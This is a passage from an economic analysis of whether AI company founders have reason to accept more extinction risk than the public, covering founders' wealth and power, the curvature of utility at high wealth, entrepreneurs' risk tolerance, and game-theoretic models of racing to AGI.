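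The financial case for Premise 2 is therefore well documented for Musk, Zuckerberg and the Anthropic founders. For Altman, the premise has to rest mainly on power, and for Hassabis, the public record doesn't settle whether it holds.

### What everyone else could expect

On the website for its share offering, Anthropic claims that well-managed AI could greatly increase economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. If AI permanently raised everybody's income by a tenth, the average person would gain about $1,400 a year, since world output is about $14,000 per person a year. Over 40 years, discounted at 3% a year, that gain is worth about $32,000 today. An Anthropic founder's stake on December 3 was worth about 900,000 times as much. If AI doubled everybody's income instead, the founder's stake would still be worth about 90,000 times the average person's gain.

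Some people would end up worse off even if AI is perfectly safe and the economy booms. A translator or programmer whose job disappears could be one of them. If success is worth 0.9 present lives to this person, the formula gives a break-even probability of −11%, so they should refuse even at zero risk. Success can be worth 1.1 present lives on average even if many people are in this position. Amodei has himself warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

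Gifts of shares would do little to close the gap. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which could support non-profits or pay particular groups of people directly. At the December 3 price, the fund was worth about $102 billion, or $13 for each person alive. Adding everything the seven founders have pledged brings that to $33. Most of the average person's gains from AI would have to come in other ways, such as cheaper services, better medicine and higher wages.

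Past inventions have spread most of their benefits that way. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in US business between 1948 and 2001 kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created. They captured about 7% at first, and then competitors eroded their extra profits by about 20% a year. Nearly all the rest went to customers through lower prices.

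If AI companies also keep 2.2% of the value of AI, and a single company earns all of that share, a founder who owns 1.4% of the company receives about 0.03% of the total. If the other 97.8% is spread evenly over 8 billion people, the founder's portion is about 2.5 million times an average person's. Almost all the benefit of success goes to other people, just as almost all the harm of extinction falls on them, but the founder would receive about 1/3,000 of the money while suffering only one of the 8 billion deaths.

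This calculation is rough. Several companies will probably divide the profits, which reduces each founder's share. But a company whose AI speeds up its own improvement might stay ahead of imitators for longer than past innovators did and keep much more than 2.2%. If it kept 20%, the founder would get 28 million times the average person's share. These ratios also compare dollar amounts, and a dollar adds far less to a rich person's life than to a poor person's.

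Nordhaus's estimate also supports an argument for building more. If a project costs $10 billion and creates $200 billion of value, a company that keeps 2.2% gets back $4.4 billion and won't start it. Economists often use this reasoning to justify subsidies for research. When AI is safe enough, a selfish builder may build too little of it, because most of the benefit goes to other people. Investors have a similar worry, and AI shares fell again on December 4 amid doubts that AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). But if investors keep paying, the cost no longer deters the builder, and the small share that innovators keep doesn't limit the risk of extinction.

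### Payment before the outcome is known

A builder can sell shares years before anyone knows whether the technology is safe. If AI kills everyone in 2035, people who sold in 2026 will have had nine years to enjoy the money. Each Anthropic founder received about $280 million in the November offering. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out that a listing could also let employees sell shares they have earned.

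Let B be the utility of rewards that the builder receives early and keeps in either outcome. Uₛ now stands for everything else that success brings. Building gives B for certain, plus Uₛ with probability 1 − p, so it is the better choice when

(1 − p) × Uₛ + B > U₀

and the break-even probability becomes

p* = 1 − (U₀ − B) / Uₛ

B counts only what building adds before extinction, whereas D, the earlier correction for a delayed catastrophe, counted the whole life that extinction cuts short.

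| Early reward B, in present lives | Modest-prize builder | Large-prize builder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

An early reward, B, worth a fifth of a present life raises the modest-prize builder's threshold from 33% to 47%. Part of the rise comes from the size of the prize, because B brings the total value of success to 1.7 present lives. If all 1.7 came after the danger had passed, the threshold would be 41%, so the bigger prize accounts for about eight points of the rise and getting B early accounts for the other five or so.

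A B of 0.2 is also high for money alone. Somebody who values a reward that much would accept a one-in-six chance of dying on the spot to get it. Some people might do that for $280 million, but a founder who already has billions on paper seems less likely to. The figure is easier to believe if B includes several years of fame and influence.

The founders keep their $280 million whether or not they build another model, so for their next decision it belongs in U₀, the life they already have, rather than in B. It may even make them more cautious, since they now have a better life to lose. Money counts towards B only if it still depends on going ahead, which for these founders mostly means the price they can get for their unsold shares. They sold only about 1.4% of their holdings in the offering. Investors are paying for the prospect of more powerful models, so the shares would probably fall if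 Anthropic announced that it would stop building them.

The prospect of early payment tempts a founder most while they are still waiting to sell their shares. Once they have sold them all, they gain nothing more from a higher share price and have less reason to take the next risk, although power might still motivate them.

The average person also has a B, but it is much smaller. Someone who gets useful help from a cheap chatbot before the outcome is known might put B at 0.02, which raises their threshold from 9% to 11%. For someone who loses a job to AI in the meantime, B is negative, and at −0.05 the threshold falls to about 5%.

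### Power as a separate prize

At Anthropic, money and power are legally separate. The special share that carries 50.1% of the votes pays nothing. Sataua explained that a founder keeps a say in how to cast those votes by holding just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the offering. A founder could therefore give away 98% of the stake, well beyond the pledge, and have as much voting power as before. Altman likewise held power at OpenAI without owning any shares. The board dismissed him in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

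An AI builder also gets political access early. Lichtenberg's article shows Amodei arriving at the White House on September 29, 2026 for a meeting about AI with other technology executives, when Anthropic's shares weren't yet on the market. This access belongs in B because a builder has it now and will have had it even if everything later goes wrong.

A builder's greatest power would come only with success. The head of a leading AI company helps decide what its systems will refuse to do, who may use them and how quickly new ones come out. If those systems became far more capable than people, these decisions could shape economies and wars. A billionaire can already buy nearly everything that is for sale, so this power is probably what makes a prize worth ten present lives believable, if anything does.

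Under Nordhaus's estimate, a builder's profit comes with much larger gains for customers. Power over how AI is used is closer to a fixed quantity, so when a few builders have more of it, everyone else has less. A success that concentrates power could therefore increase the builder's prize while pushing the average person's below 1.1. But power is easier to lose than money in a bank account. A government could take control of the technology, or the trust could use its majority on Anthropic's board to replace the chief executive.

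### The chance of losing the race

The calculation so far assumes that the builder wins if humanity survives. But the company might fall behind, leaving its founder with worthless shares and no say over the technology that succeeds. Even at OpenAI, the best-known AI company, annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

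Suppose a builder who loses the race gets only what the average person gets from success, 1.1 present lives. Success is then worth, to a builder, the average of the winner's prize and 1.1, weighted by the chance of winning.

| Chance of winning, if humanity survives | Modest-prize builder | Large-prize builder |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 90% |
| 50% | 23% | 82% |
| 20% | 15% | 65% |
| 5% | 11% | 35% |

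This objection greatly weakens the argument about the modest-prize builder, whose threshold at a one-in-five chance of winning is 15%, not far above the average person's 9%. It matters much less for the large-prize builder, who accepts nearly four times the average person's risk even with a 5% chance of winning. Builders also act on the chance they believe they have, and people who start companies to compete with Google are unlikely to underestimate theirs.

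A builder who loses the race can still gain more than an average person. Google and Amazon together owned about $316 billion of Anthropic on November 20, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, so Google's shareholders would profit even if Anthropic beat Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind. A founder who sells shares before the race is decided also keeps the proceeds after losing. If the modest-prize builder has a one-in-five chance of winning and an early reward of 0.2, the threshold is 32%, almost exactly what it was when winning was certain and all the rewards came at the end.

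## What more wealth is worth to someone already rich

An AI founder can gain hundreds of thousands of times as much money from success as the average person does. But the break-even formula uses utility, and a second billion dollars improves a life much less than the first. If more money does almost nothing for a founder who already has billions, success is worth barely more than the life they have now, and a selfish founder has almost no reason to risk dying for it. This is the most damaging objection to the simple model, because a critic can accept that builders get vastly more money than anyone else and still deny that they should accept more risk.

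Economists use a number called risk aversion, or γ (gamma), to describe how quickly an extra dollar becomes worth less to a person as they consume more. When a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. To someone who consumes 1,000 times the average, an extra dollar is worth a thousandth of what it's worth to the average person if γ is 1, and a millionth if γ is 2. The number is called risk aversion because a person with γ above 0 turns down an even bet of $100, since the $100 they might lose matters more to them than the $100 they might win.

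### What a year of life is worth

To work out a break-even probability, we need to know both γ and how good it is to be alive at all, compared with consuming a bit more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones took the second value from the prices people put on small risks of death.

Americans trade money against risks of death at a rate of roughly $10 million per life. Someone who trades at that rate would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 per year of life. Average US consumption is about $40,000 per person per year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

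A year is worth more than everything a person consumes in it because the $250,000 values everything at the price of the last dollar. The first few thousand dollars, which pay for food and shelter, are worth far more than the last few. If every dollar were worth the same, the ratio would be one.

In symbols, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is

u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, and u′(c) is the utility that one more unit of consumption adds. Now set average US consumption to 1, and choose units of utility so that u′(1) is also 1. The ratio of six then means that u(1) = 6, and the two standard cases are

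γ = 1: u = 6 + ln c

γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/c

Death is still 0. The average present life is now 6 instead of 1, which makes no difference to the break-even probability, because the formula uses only the ratio of success to the present life. (The average person in this section is an average American, since the scale comes from US figures.)

The two curves start out together, but the logarithm keeps rising slowly forever, while utility with γ = 2 never exceeds 7. With γ = 2, a life with unlimited wealth is therefore worth at most 7/6 (about 1.17) times as much to an average American as their present life.

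### Three gambles

Suppose AI multiplies an average person's consumption by ten. With logarithmic utility, their utility goes from 6 to 6 + ln 10, or 8.30, and the break-even probability is 1 − 6/8.30, or 28%. A builder who starts at the average and ends up consuming 10,000 times as much goes from 6 to 15.21, so their break-even probability is 61%.

But a builder may already be rich when the decision comes. One who consumes 1,000 times the average, or $40 million a year, already has a utility of 12.91. An Anthropic founder could afford that by spending less than 1% a year of the $5.8 billion that would remain after the giving pledge. Increasing consumption to 10,000 times the average raises utility to 15.21, so the break-even probability of extinction is only 15%.

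| Person and gamble | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average person whose consumption rises tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Builder who starts at the average and reaches 10,000 times it | 61% | 14% |
| Builder already at 1,000 times the average who reaches 10,000 | 15% | 0.013% |

In the payoff asymmetry argument, the builder is in the second row. Some founders may have been close to that row when they started their companies, but a few funding rounds move them to the third.

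With logarithmic utility, the asymmetry can vanish. An average person should accept up to about a 15% risk of extinction for a threefold rise in consumption. If AI triples everyone else's consumption and multiplies the rich builder's by ten, the builder has the same threshold as everyone else.

With γ = 2 the result reverses, and the rich builder should be more cautious than people with less. The builder at 1,000 has a utility of 6.999 out of a possible 7, so unlimited wealth would add only 0.001. That justifies a risk of no more than 1 in 7,000, about 0.014%. An average American should accept a slightly larger risk for a rise of $40 a year.

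By the same arithmetic, the large-prize builder, for whom success is worth ten present lives, would need a utility of 60. With logarithmic utility and an average starting point, that takes about 3 × 10²³ times the average consumption, or roughly 100 trillion times the output of the whole world. With γ = 2, no amount is enough. So on either curve, the large-prize builder must want something besides more consumption. The modest-prize builder's 1.5 lives are easier to reach on the logarithmic curve. Someone starting from the average needs about 20 times as much consumption, and someone already at 1,000 times the average needs 635 times their current consumption.

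### Jones's own cutoffs

Jones asked what society, rather than an AI builder, should do. His main model has a planner who adds up everyone's utility. AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone when people switch it on. The cutoff is the highest risk the planner should accept. Jones also considered two larger benefits. In one case, AI also halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In the other, AI immediately makes consumption infinite.

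| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption gives a cutoff of 7.1%. Without ordinary growth, the cutoff would be 14%. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half for impatience (after an adjustment for births) and half for the chance of dying. At that rate, a constant utility of 6 is worth 6/0.02, or 300 in total, and the ceiling of 7 is worth 350, which gives a cutoff of 1 − 300/350, or 14%. Ordinary growth makes life without AI worth more than 300, so the actual cutoff is lower.

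But consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, which takes people halfway to the ceiling. Life without AI is then worth 325, and the cutoff falls to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. If AI brings 10% growth instead of instant riches, success is worth 342 and the cutoff is 4.9%. The gambles above leave out ordinary growth, so they overstate the risk people should accept. For a builder at 1,000 times the average whose consumption would also grow by 2% a year, the limit falls from 0.014% to 0.007%.

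Longer life changes the result substantially, as it did in Bostrom's model, because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. At γ = 2, halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 29%. The same calculation for the builder at 1,000 gives about 25%, nearly all of it for the extra years. A rich builder might therefore gamble for a longer life, but not because of the fortune, since everybody else would accept a slightly higher risk for the same reason.

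Jones's results also depend on how the planner counts people. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), by the blogger harsimony, lets AI speed up population growth as well. A cutoff of 30% in the original model then becomes 52%, 36% or 8%, depending on how much weight the planner gives to a larger population, and a purely selfish builder gives it none.

A simpler model from the same paper shows the reversal for rich people clearly. Every year of using AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption, the ratio of the gain to the risk. For an average American, a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption. On the logarithmic curve, this value reaches ten only after 40 years of AI, when they are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. With γ = 2, they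 stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is five, which is already below their initial six, so they should never start.

In that model, anyone who already consumes more than 55 times the average, about $2.2 million a year, values a year of life at more than ten years of consumption. That person would never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility and the lower risk. Jones likewise wrote that poor people should be more willing to gamble with their lives for higher living standards, and the rich "much less willing to take such gambles".

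### How steep the curve is

The direction of the asymmetry depends on the value of γ, which economists disagree about. Jones treats values of 1 and above as the relevant ones, and dislikes the implication of values at or below 1, that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death. harsimony puts measured values at around 1.5.

The economist Danial Lashkari of the New York Fed arrived at much lower values of γ in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), a response to later work by Jones. Lashkari worked backwards from estimates that when income rises by 10%, the price people put on their lives rises by 5% to 10%. In Jones's framework, the ratio of the second percentage to the first equals γ plus one-sixth (the one-sixth comes from the value of six for a year of life), so γ would be between about 0.3 and 0.8.

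The table below gives everyone the same tenfold gain and varies only γ.

| γ | Average person | Builder already at 1,000 times the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.83 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 28% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.01% |

The turning point is γ = 0.83, where the price of life rises in proportion to income. Above that, people become more careful with their lives relative to their money as they get richer, so a rich builder should accept less risk than the average person for the same proportional gain, and below it, more. Lashkari's whole range is at or below the turning point, so if he is right, the reversal disappears. At γ = 0.5, a rich enough life can be worth even ten present lives. Someone starting from average consumption would need about 800 times as much, and a builder already at 1,000 times the average would need a further 112-fold rise.

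I would not put much weight on any of these values for the very richest people, because such estimates are mostly based on ordinary workers and comparisons between countries.

 None of the estimates follows anybody who consumes a thousand times the average.

The curves also give implausible results far from the average. With γ = 2, a builder who consumes 1,000 times the US average should value a year of life at about $280 billion and pay $11 million to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, which is roughly the risk in a few hours' driving. With logarithmic utility, the payment is about $21,000. γ = 2 also implies that anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the US average, or about $5,700 a year, would be better off dead, yet billions of people live on less than that and plainly want to stay alive.

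Some very rich people take risks that γ = 2 would rule out. Jeff Bezos flew on one of his own company's rockets in 2021. If γ is 2, no sum of money could compensate someone that rich for a risk of death above 1 in 7,000, and crewed rockets have historically been far more dangerous than that. Perhaps Bezos thought this one was much safer. If he didn't, then either extra money is worth more to the very rich than γ = 2 implies, or he got something from the flight other than consumption. Both possibilities support the payoff asymmetry argument.

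In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner point out that γ in models like Jones's also describes how people like to spread their consumption over time, and that it isn't obvious the same value describes how much existential risk humanity would accept. They were writing about a planner, but the concern also applies to a builder, because weighing a 10% chance of death is very different from the everyday choices economists use to measure γ.

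### Wellbeing at very high wealth

Asking rich people how they feel about their lives is another way to find the shape of the curve. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), Matthew Killingsworth found that wellbeing rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income, which is the γ = 1 pattern, and that it rises as steeply for higher earners as for lower ones.

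Killingsworth later compared the life satisfaction of more than 33,000 working Americans with that of millionaires from around the world and people on the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans, two groups from earlier studies. On a seven-point scale, people earning about $100,000 a year averaged about 4.6 and the rich between 5.5 and 6, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). The lowest earners averaged just above 4. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* reports that the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times the gap between middle and low earners.

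More money seems to add much less to the happiness of people who are already millionaires. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) analysed two surveys of just over 2,000 millionaires each, across 17 countries. In the first, only respondents with at least $8 million were more satisfied than those with $1.5–2.9 million. In the second, the threshold was $10 million. Even then the differences were small. Average satisfaction across the wealth groups ranged from 5.79 to 5.97 out of 7 in the first survey, and average happiness from 7.72 to 8.03 out of 10 in the second.

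These scores can't go straight into the break-even formula, because nobody knows which score is as bad as death. As a rough illustration, suppose it's the lowest, 1 out of 7. A life at 6 is then worth 1.39 times a life at 4.6, so moving from 4.6 to 6 justifies a 28% risk of death. Moving from 5.79 to 5.97 justifies less than 4%. Because the scale stops at 7, any large gains at the top wouldn't show up. All of these studies are also correlational, so the pattern may arise because happier people are better at making money.

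A builder's choice depends on how much they expect money to do for them, and they may expect too much. Donnelly and colleagues asked the second group how much more wealth would make them perfectly happy. The most common answer was ten times what they had, and the answers followed the same pattern at every level of wealth. People with logarithmic utility would also want the same multiple however much they had. But when asked how much more wealth would raise their happiness by one point, 37% said that no increase would. The top wealth group in that survey began at $10 million, about a three-thousandth of an Anthropic founder's stake in early December 2026.

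### Power, rank and projects

Consumption may be the wrong measure of what more wealth is worth to the rich. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that millionaires value money because it gives them control over their time, helps them reach their goals and brings them status, though their surveys couldn't test any of this. Leckelt, König and colleagues (2022), in *The personality traits of self-made and inherited millionaires*, point to political influence, which the rich exert through foundations, lobbying and media campaigns.

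Rank, ambitious projects and a lasting reputation needn't lose value the way consumption does as someone gets richer. Rank is relative, so moving from tenth-richest person to first may take another hundred billion dollars and change nothing about how someone lives. A project such as curing a disease or settling another planet can use up any fortune. A builder may also want to be remembered after death, which requires that humanity survive.

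At γ = 2, the builder at 1,000 has a utility of 6.999. Power, rank and projects would together have to add another 3.5 to make them a modest-prize builder, with a threshold of 33%. That is three and a half times the gain from moving from average American consumption to unlimited wealth, which adds only 1. To make them a large-prize builder, these motives would have to add 63 times that gain.

Some people may well be like that, and they may be more likely than others to start AI companies. But this is a claim about unusual personalities, and a founder's shareholding isn't evidence for it. Power might also have diminishing returns, and the head of a leading AI company already has a great deal of it.

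Stopping could also make builders poorer than they are now, which lowers U₀. Suppose giving up on AI would cut a builder's consumption from 1,000 times the average to 100 times, while carrying on would preserve it. With logarithmic utility, the builder should accept up to an 18% risk of death to avoid the loss, slightly more than for a tenfold gain. With γ = 2, the figure is 0.13%, because a person at 100 times the average is still very close to the ceiling on utility. Losing rank or purpose might hurt a good deal more.

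### Whether founders are unusually willing to take risks

Jones has suggested another way the asymmetry could hold. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), he said that if the people designing AI are more tolerant of risk than the average person, they may be more willing to take these gambles. He makes the point more briefly in the slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), where he comments on the 33% result for logarithmic utility, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Slides from November 2025 repeat the comment.

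Entrepreneurs describe themselves as more willing to take risks than other people do. *Risk Preference and Entrepreneurial Investment at the Top of the Wealth Distribution* (Fossen, König and Schröder, 2020) used a German survey that asks people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Business owners worth at least €1 million averaged 6.9, compared with 5.7 for other people that wealthy. Among the less wealthy, business owners averaged 6.2 and everyone else 5.1. The wealthy owners also acted on their willingness to take risks, keeping 52% of their wealth in their own businesses, compared with 29% for the less wealthy owners. Leckelt and colleagues found that 1,125 German millionaires were more tolerant of risk than the general population, and that the self-made were the most tolerant. Both studies draw on the same survey, so they don't independently confirm each other.

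The results are weaker when researchers offer people real gambles. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, studied 999 people at shared offices for start-ups in the Boston area and St. Louis. For filling in a survey, each could take a $5 gift card or enter a lottery for a $2,000 one, with an expected value of $2. On this choice and two self-ratings, founders were 22% to 41% more tolerant of risk than employees who had never filed a patent, and chief executives who hadn't founded their companies were 13% to 24% more tolerant than those employees. The founders' lead over the executives was smallest on the lottery, the only measure that wasn't self-reported. The study also doesn't show whether tolerance of risk leads people to start companies or results from starting one.

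*Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag, 2014) reports a larger Dutch experiment with 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees. Participants chose between a 50% chance of €300 and a certain sum that rose in steps from €25 to €250, and a few, picked at random, received real money. The entrepreneurs rated their own willingness to take risks higher than the managers rated theirs, but the two groups made much the same choices. Both were somewhat more willing to take risks than the employees.

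The entrepreneurs stood out for their lower aversion to losses. When a bet could cost them money, they weighed each euro of loss as heavily as 1.11 euros of gain, compared with 1.18 for managers and 1.23 for employees. It's unclear whether this would make an AI builder more or less willing to risk extinction. Someone who minds losses less may worry less about losing their life, but may also find it easier to give up a fortune.

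Two other studies contradict the stereotype more strongly. Holm, Opper and Nee (2013) compared 700 chief executives in China's Yangzi delta with 200 other people and found no difference in attitudes to ordinary risk, though the executives were more willing to take chances when competing with or trusting others. In *The myth of the risk-tolerant entrepreneur*, Xu and Ruef found that people starting businesses were more averse to financial risk than others in a representative US sample.

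Even a large difference in risk aversion would produce only a small gap between the risks that builders and the public should accept. Suppose builders have a γ of 1 and the public a γ of 2, a far bigger difference than any of these experiments found. For a tenfold gain, the builder at 1,000 should accept a 15% risk and the average person 13%. Caring less about death also makes little difference. If the builder values an average year of life at three years of consumption instead of six, the 15% rises only to 19%. For money alone to produce a wide gap, the builder's γ has to be well below 1.

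The Dutch choices do imply values that low for entrepreneurs and managers, between 0 and 0.21. But they imply only 0.21 to 0.37 for ordinary employees, which mainly shows that people treat a €300 bet very differently from a bet on their whole standard of living.

These averages may also not describe the founders of the leading AI companies. Of the Dutch entrepreneurs, 43% had at most one employee, and the richest person in the German millionaire study had €131 million. The AI founders are a handful of the many millions of people who have started businesses, and they reached their position partly by making very large bets that paid off. They could be far bolder than the typical entrepreneur without visibly changing these results.

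## When someone else would build it anyway

Most of the thresholds so far assume that if the builder stops, nobody else builds. But builders often say that a rival would build the same technology anyway. If they're right, stopping doesn't protect them, because the rival's AI could kill them just as their own could. And if the rival's AI works, the rival gets the prize.

### Adding a rival to the formula

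Suppose the rival's AI would kill everyone with probability q, and the builder's life after a rival's success would be worth Uᵣ. Standing aside is then worth (1 − q) × Uᵣ, where it used to be worth U₀, and the break-even probability becomes

p* = 1 − (1 − q) × Uᵣ / Uₛ

In the table below, a builder who stands aside gets what the average person gets from success, so Uᵣ is 1.1.

| Person | Nobody else builds | Rival with no risk | Rival with 20% risk | Rival with 50% risk |
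|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 9% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Modest-prize builder | 33% | 27% | 41% | 63% |
| Large-prize builder | 90% | 89% | 91% | 95% |

A perfectly safe rival makes the modest-prize builder more careful, because standing aside now brings 1.1 present lives at no risk. A dangerous rival makes that builder less careful. The large-prize builder's threshold hardly moves, since it was already near its maximum.

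The average person's threshold changes the most. They get 1.1 whoever wins, so they want the safer of the two to build. If the rival's risk really is 50%, the average person and the modest-prize builder disagree only when the builder's own risk is between 50% and 63%. So a selfish builder does roughly what the public would want, provided the builder is right that the rival is reckless and the builder's AI would replace the rival's.

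If the two risks are equal, they don't affect the decision, and any personal advantage from winning is enough reason to build. At a 99% risk of extinction, for example, the modest-prize builder compares a 1% chance of 1.5 with a 1% chance of 1.1, and builds.

A small advantage doesn't justify adding much risk, though. The modest-prize builder's chance of survival must be at least 73% of what it would be if the rival built the AI (1.1 divided by 1.5), while the large-prize builder's must be only 11%. For a very rich builder who cares only about consumption, the figure is close to 100%. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) assumes that the loser of a race consumes 20% to 30% less than the winner, partly because Japan's income per person had reached about 77% of America's by 1980. On the logarithmic curve, a builder at 1,000 times average consumption should accept less than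 a 3% risk of death to avoid losing 30% of that consumption. In Currie's model, competitors stop racing for this reason once they are rich enough.

### Why the size of the catastrophe cancels

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analysed a race in which both competitors run the same risk. There are two players, and the game ends when one of them deploys AGI. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability 1 − p the AGI works and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share s. With probability p it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. In this report's notation, the payoffs are

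Leader: (1 − p) × (1 − s) × V − p × D − I

Follower: (1 − p) × s × V − p × D

A player wants to go first when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. Both contain p × D, so it cancels, which leaves

(1 − p) × (1 − 2s) × V > I

Suppose the prize is 50, the cost is 10, and there is a 20% risk of damage of 200 to each player, with nothing for the follower. The leader expects 40 − 40 − 10, or −10, and the follower expects −40. Both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get zero. But each would rather lose 10 than 40, so each tries to go first. If the damage doubles to 400, the payoffs become −50 and −80, which still leaves the leader ahead by 30.

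In this example, a player goes first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect to lose. Doubling the damage raises the upper limit to 112.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so the region grows. Players still deploy whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5, but in more of those cases they would have been better off if nobody had.

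The size of the damage cancels out of a player's decision, but its probability still has some effect because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. At a 90% risk, a player goes first only if the prize is above 100, so with a prize of 50, each would rather let the other go first.

Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back normally survives. The damage from a nuclear strike therefore counts only against striking, and the greater it is, the stronger the reason to hold back. In the AGI race, Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at the same moment and at the same risk, so holding back doesn't protect anyone.

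The damage matters again if players think their own AI is safer than the rival's. Suppose a player puts their own risk at 20% and the rival's at 30%. Going first then reduces the expected damage by 10% of 200, or 20, which is more than the cost of 10. This player should deploy even if the AGI is worth nothing. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and points to Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all justified their companies partly by the dangers of leaving AI to others. The premium grows with the damage, so the players most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest incentive to go first. Two rivals can each believe that the other's AI is more dangerous, though they can't both be right.

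The incentive to go first also depends on how much more the winner gains than the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that the winner would take everything. Even if the winner's AI did what its makers wanted, the winner would still face other catastrophic risks, such as misuse of the technology.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan examined two ways to change the payoffs. One is a private liability that only the leader bears, so it doesn't cancel out. In the example, a liability of 200, equal to the damage to one player, raises the point of deployment from 12.5 to 62.5. Players then go ahead only if the project would have paid for itself before counting the liability. Tan recommends twice that amount (2D, or 400 here) because the catastrophe hits both players. This raises the point of deployment to 112.5, where the gains just cover the two players'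 combined expected losses.

Tan proposes that the leader hand over the money before deployment, because nobody could collect it from a builder who had died. The leader would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. Tan acknowledges that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still raise the threshold for deployment somewhat.

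The other remedy is to give the follower part of the prize. The required share is

s* = p × D / (I + 2 × p × D)

which is 44% in the example. That share closes the suicide region and also brings deployment to the socially best point of 112.5. With an equal split, nobody wants to go first, because the leader pays the cost and gets no more than the follower.

Smaller shares have much less effect. If the follower gets 20%, the point of deployment rises only from 12.5 to 21. The larger the damage relative to the cost of building, the closer the required share comes to half. For something as bad as extinction, the two players would have to split the prize almost equally.

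Tan suggests sharing the winner's prize through a "windfall clause," which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 as a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits for the common good. But in Tan's model, the money has to make losing more attractive to the rival. A gift to the whole world reduces the winner's prize but adds almost nothing to what a rival builder gets by losing. The Anthropic founders' giving pledge has the same limitation.

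Power is also harder to share than money. Money from the winner would do little to satisfy a builder who mainly wants to decide how the most capable AI behaves, so competitors would probably have to share control as well, for instance through a joint project.

### When a shared danger does deter

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the policy research organisation RAND, reached a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between cautious and accelerated development. If either accelerates, both incur a shared cost c. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than half.

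Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| This country's choice | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerated | 84 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival is cautious, accelerating gains 24 and costs c. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and end up with 50 each, though they could have had 60 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off cooperating. If c is 40, neither country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, so mutual restraint is stable. In general, it is stable when

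(0.5 − x) × (A − B) < c

If the rival accelerates, however, c appears in both payoffs and cancels. Accelerating is then better by 24 no matter how large c is, so mutual acceleration is stable too. This is Tan's result. The two models differ because Tan assumes the rival is already going ahead, while Abraham and colleagues start before either country has committed.

Abraham and colleagues also model the countries choosing over many rounds, any of which could produce AGI. The countries can then stay cautious even when c is only 10, if caution has a higher payoff before AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI per round, that payoff must be about 1.6 higher per round than the payoff from accelerating alone. With a 50% chance, it must be 14 higher, so caution becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

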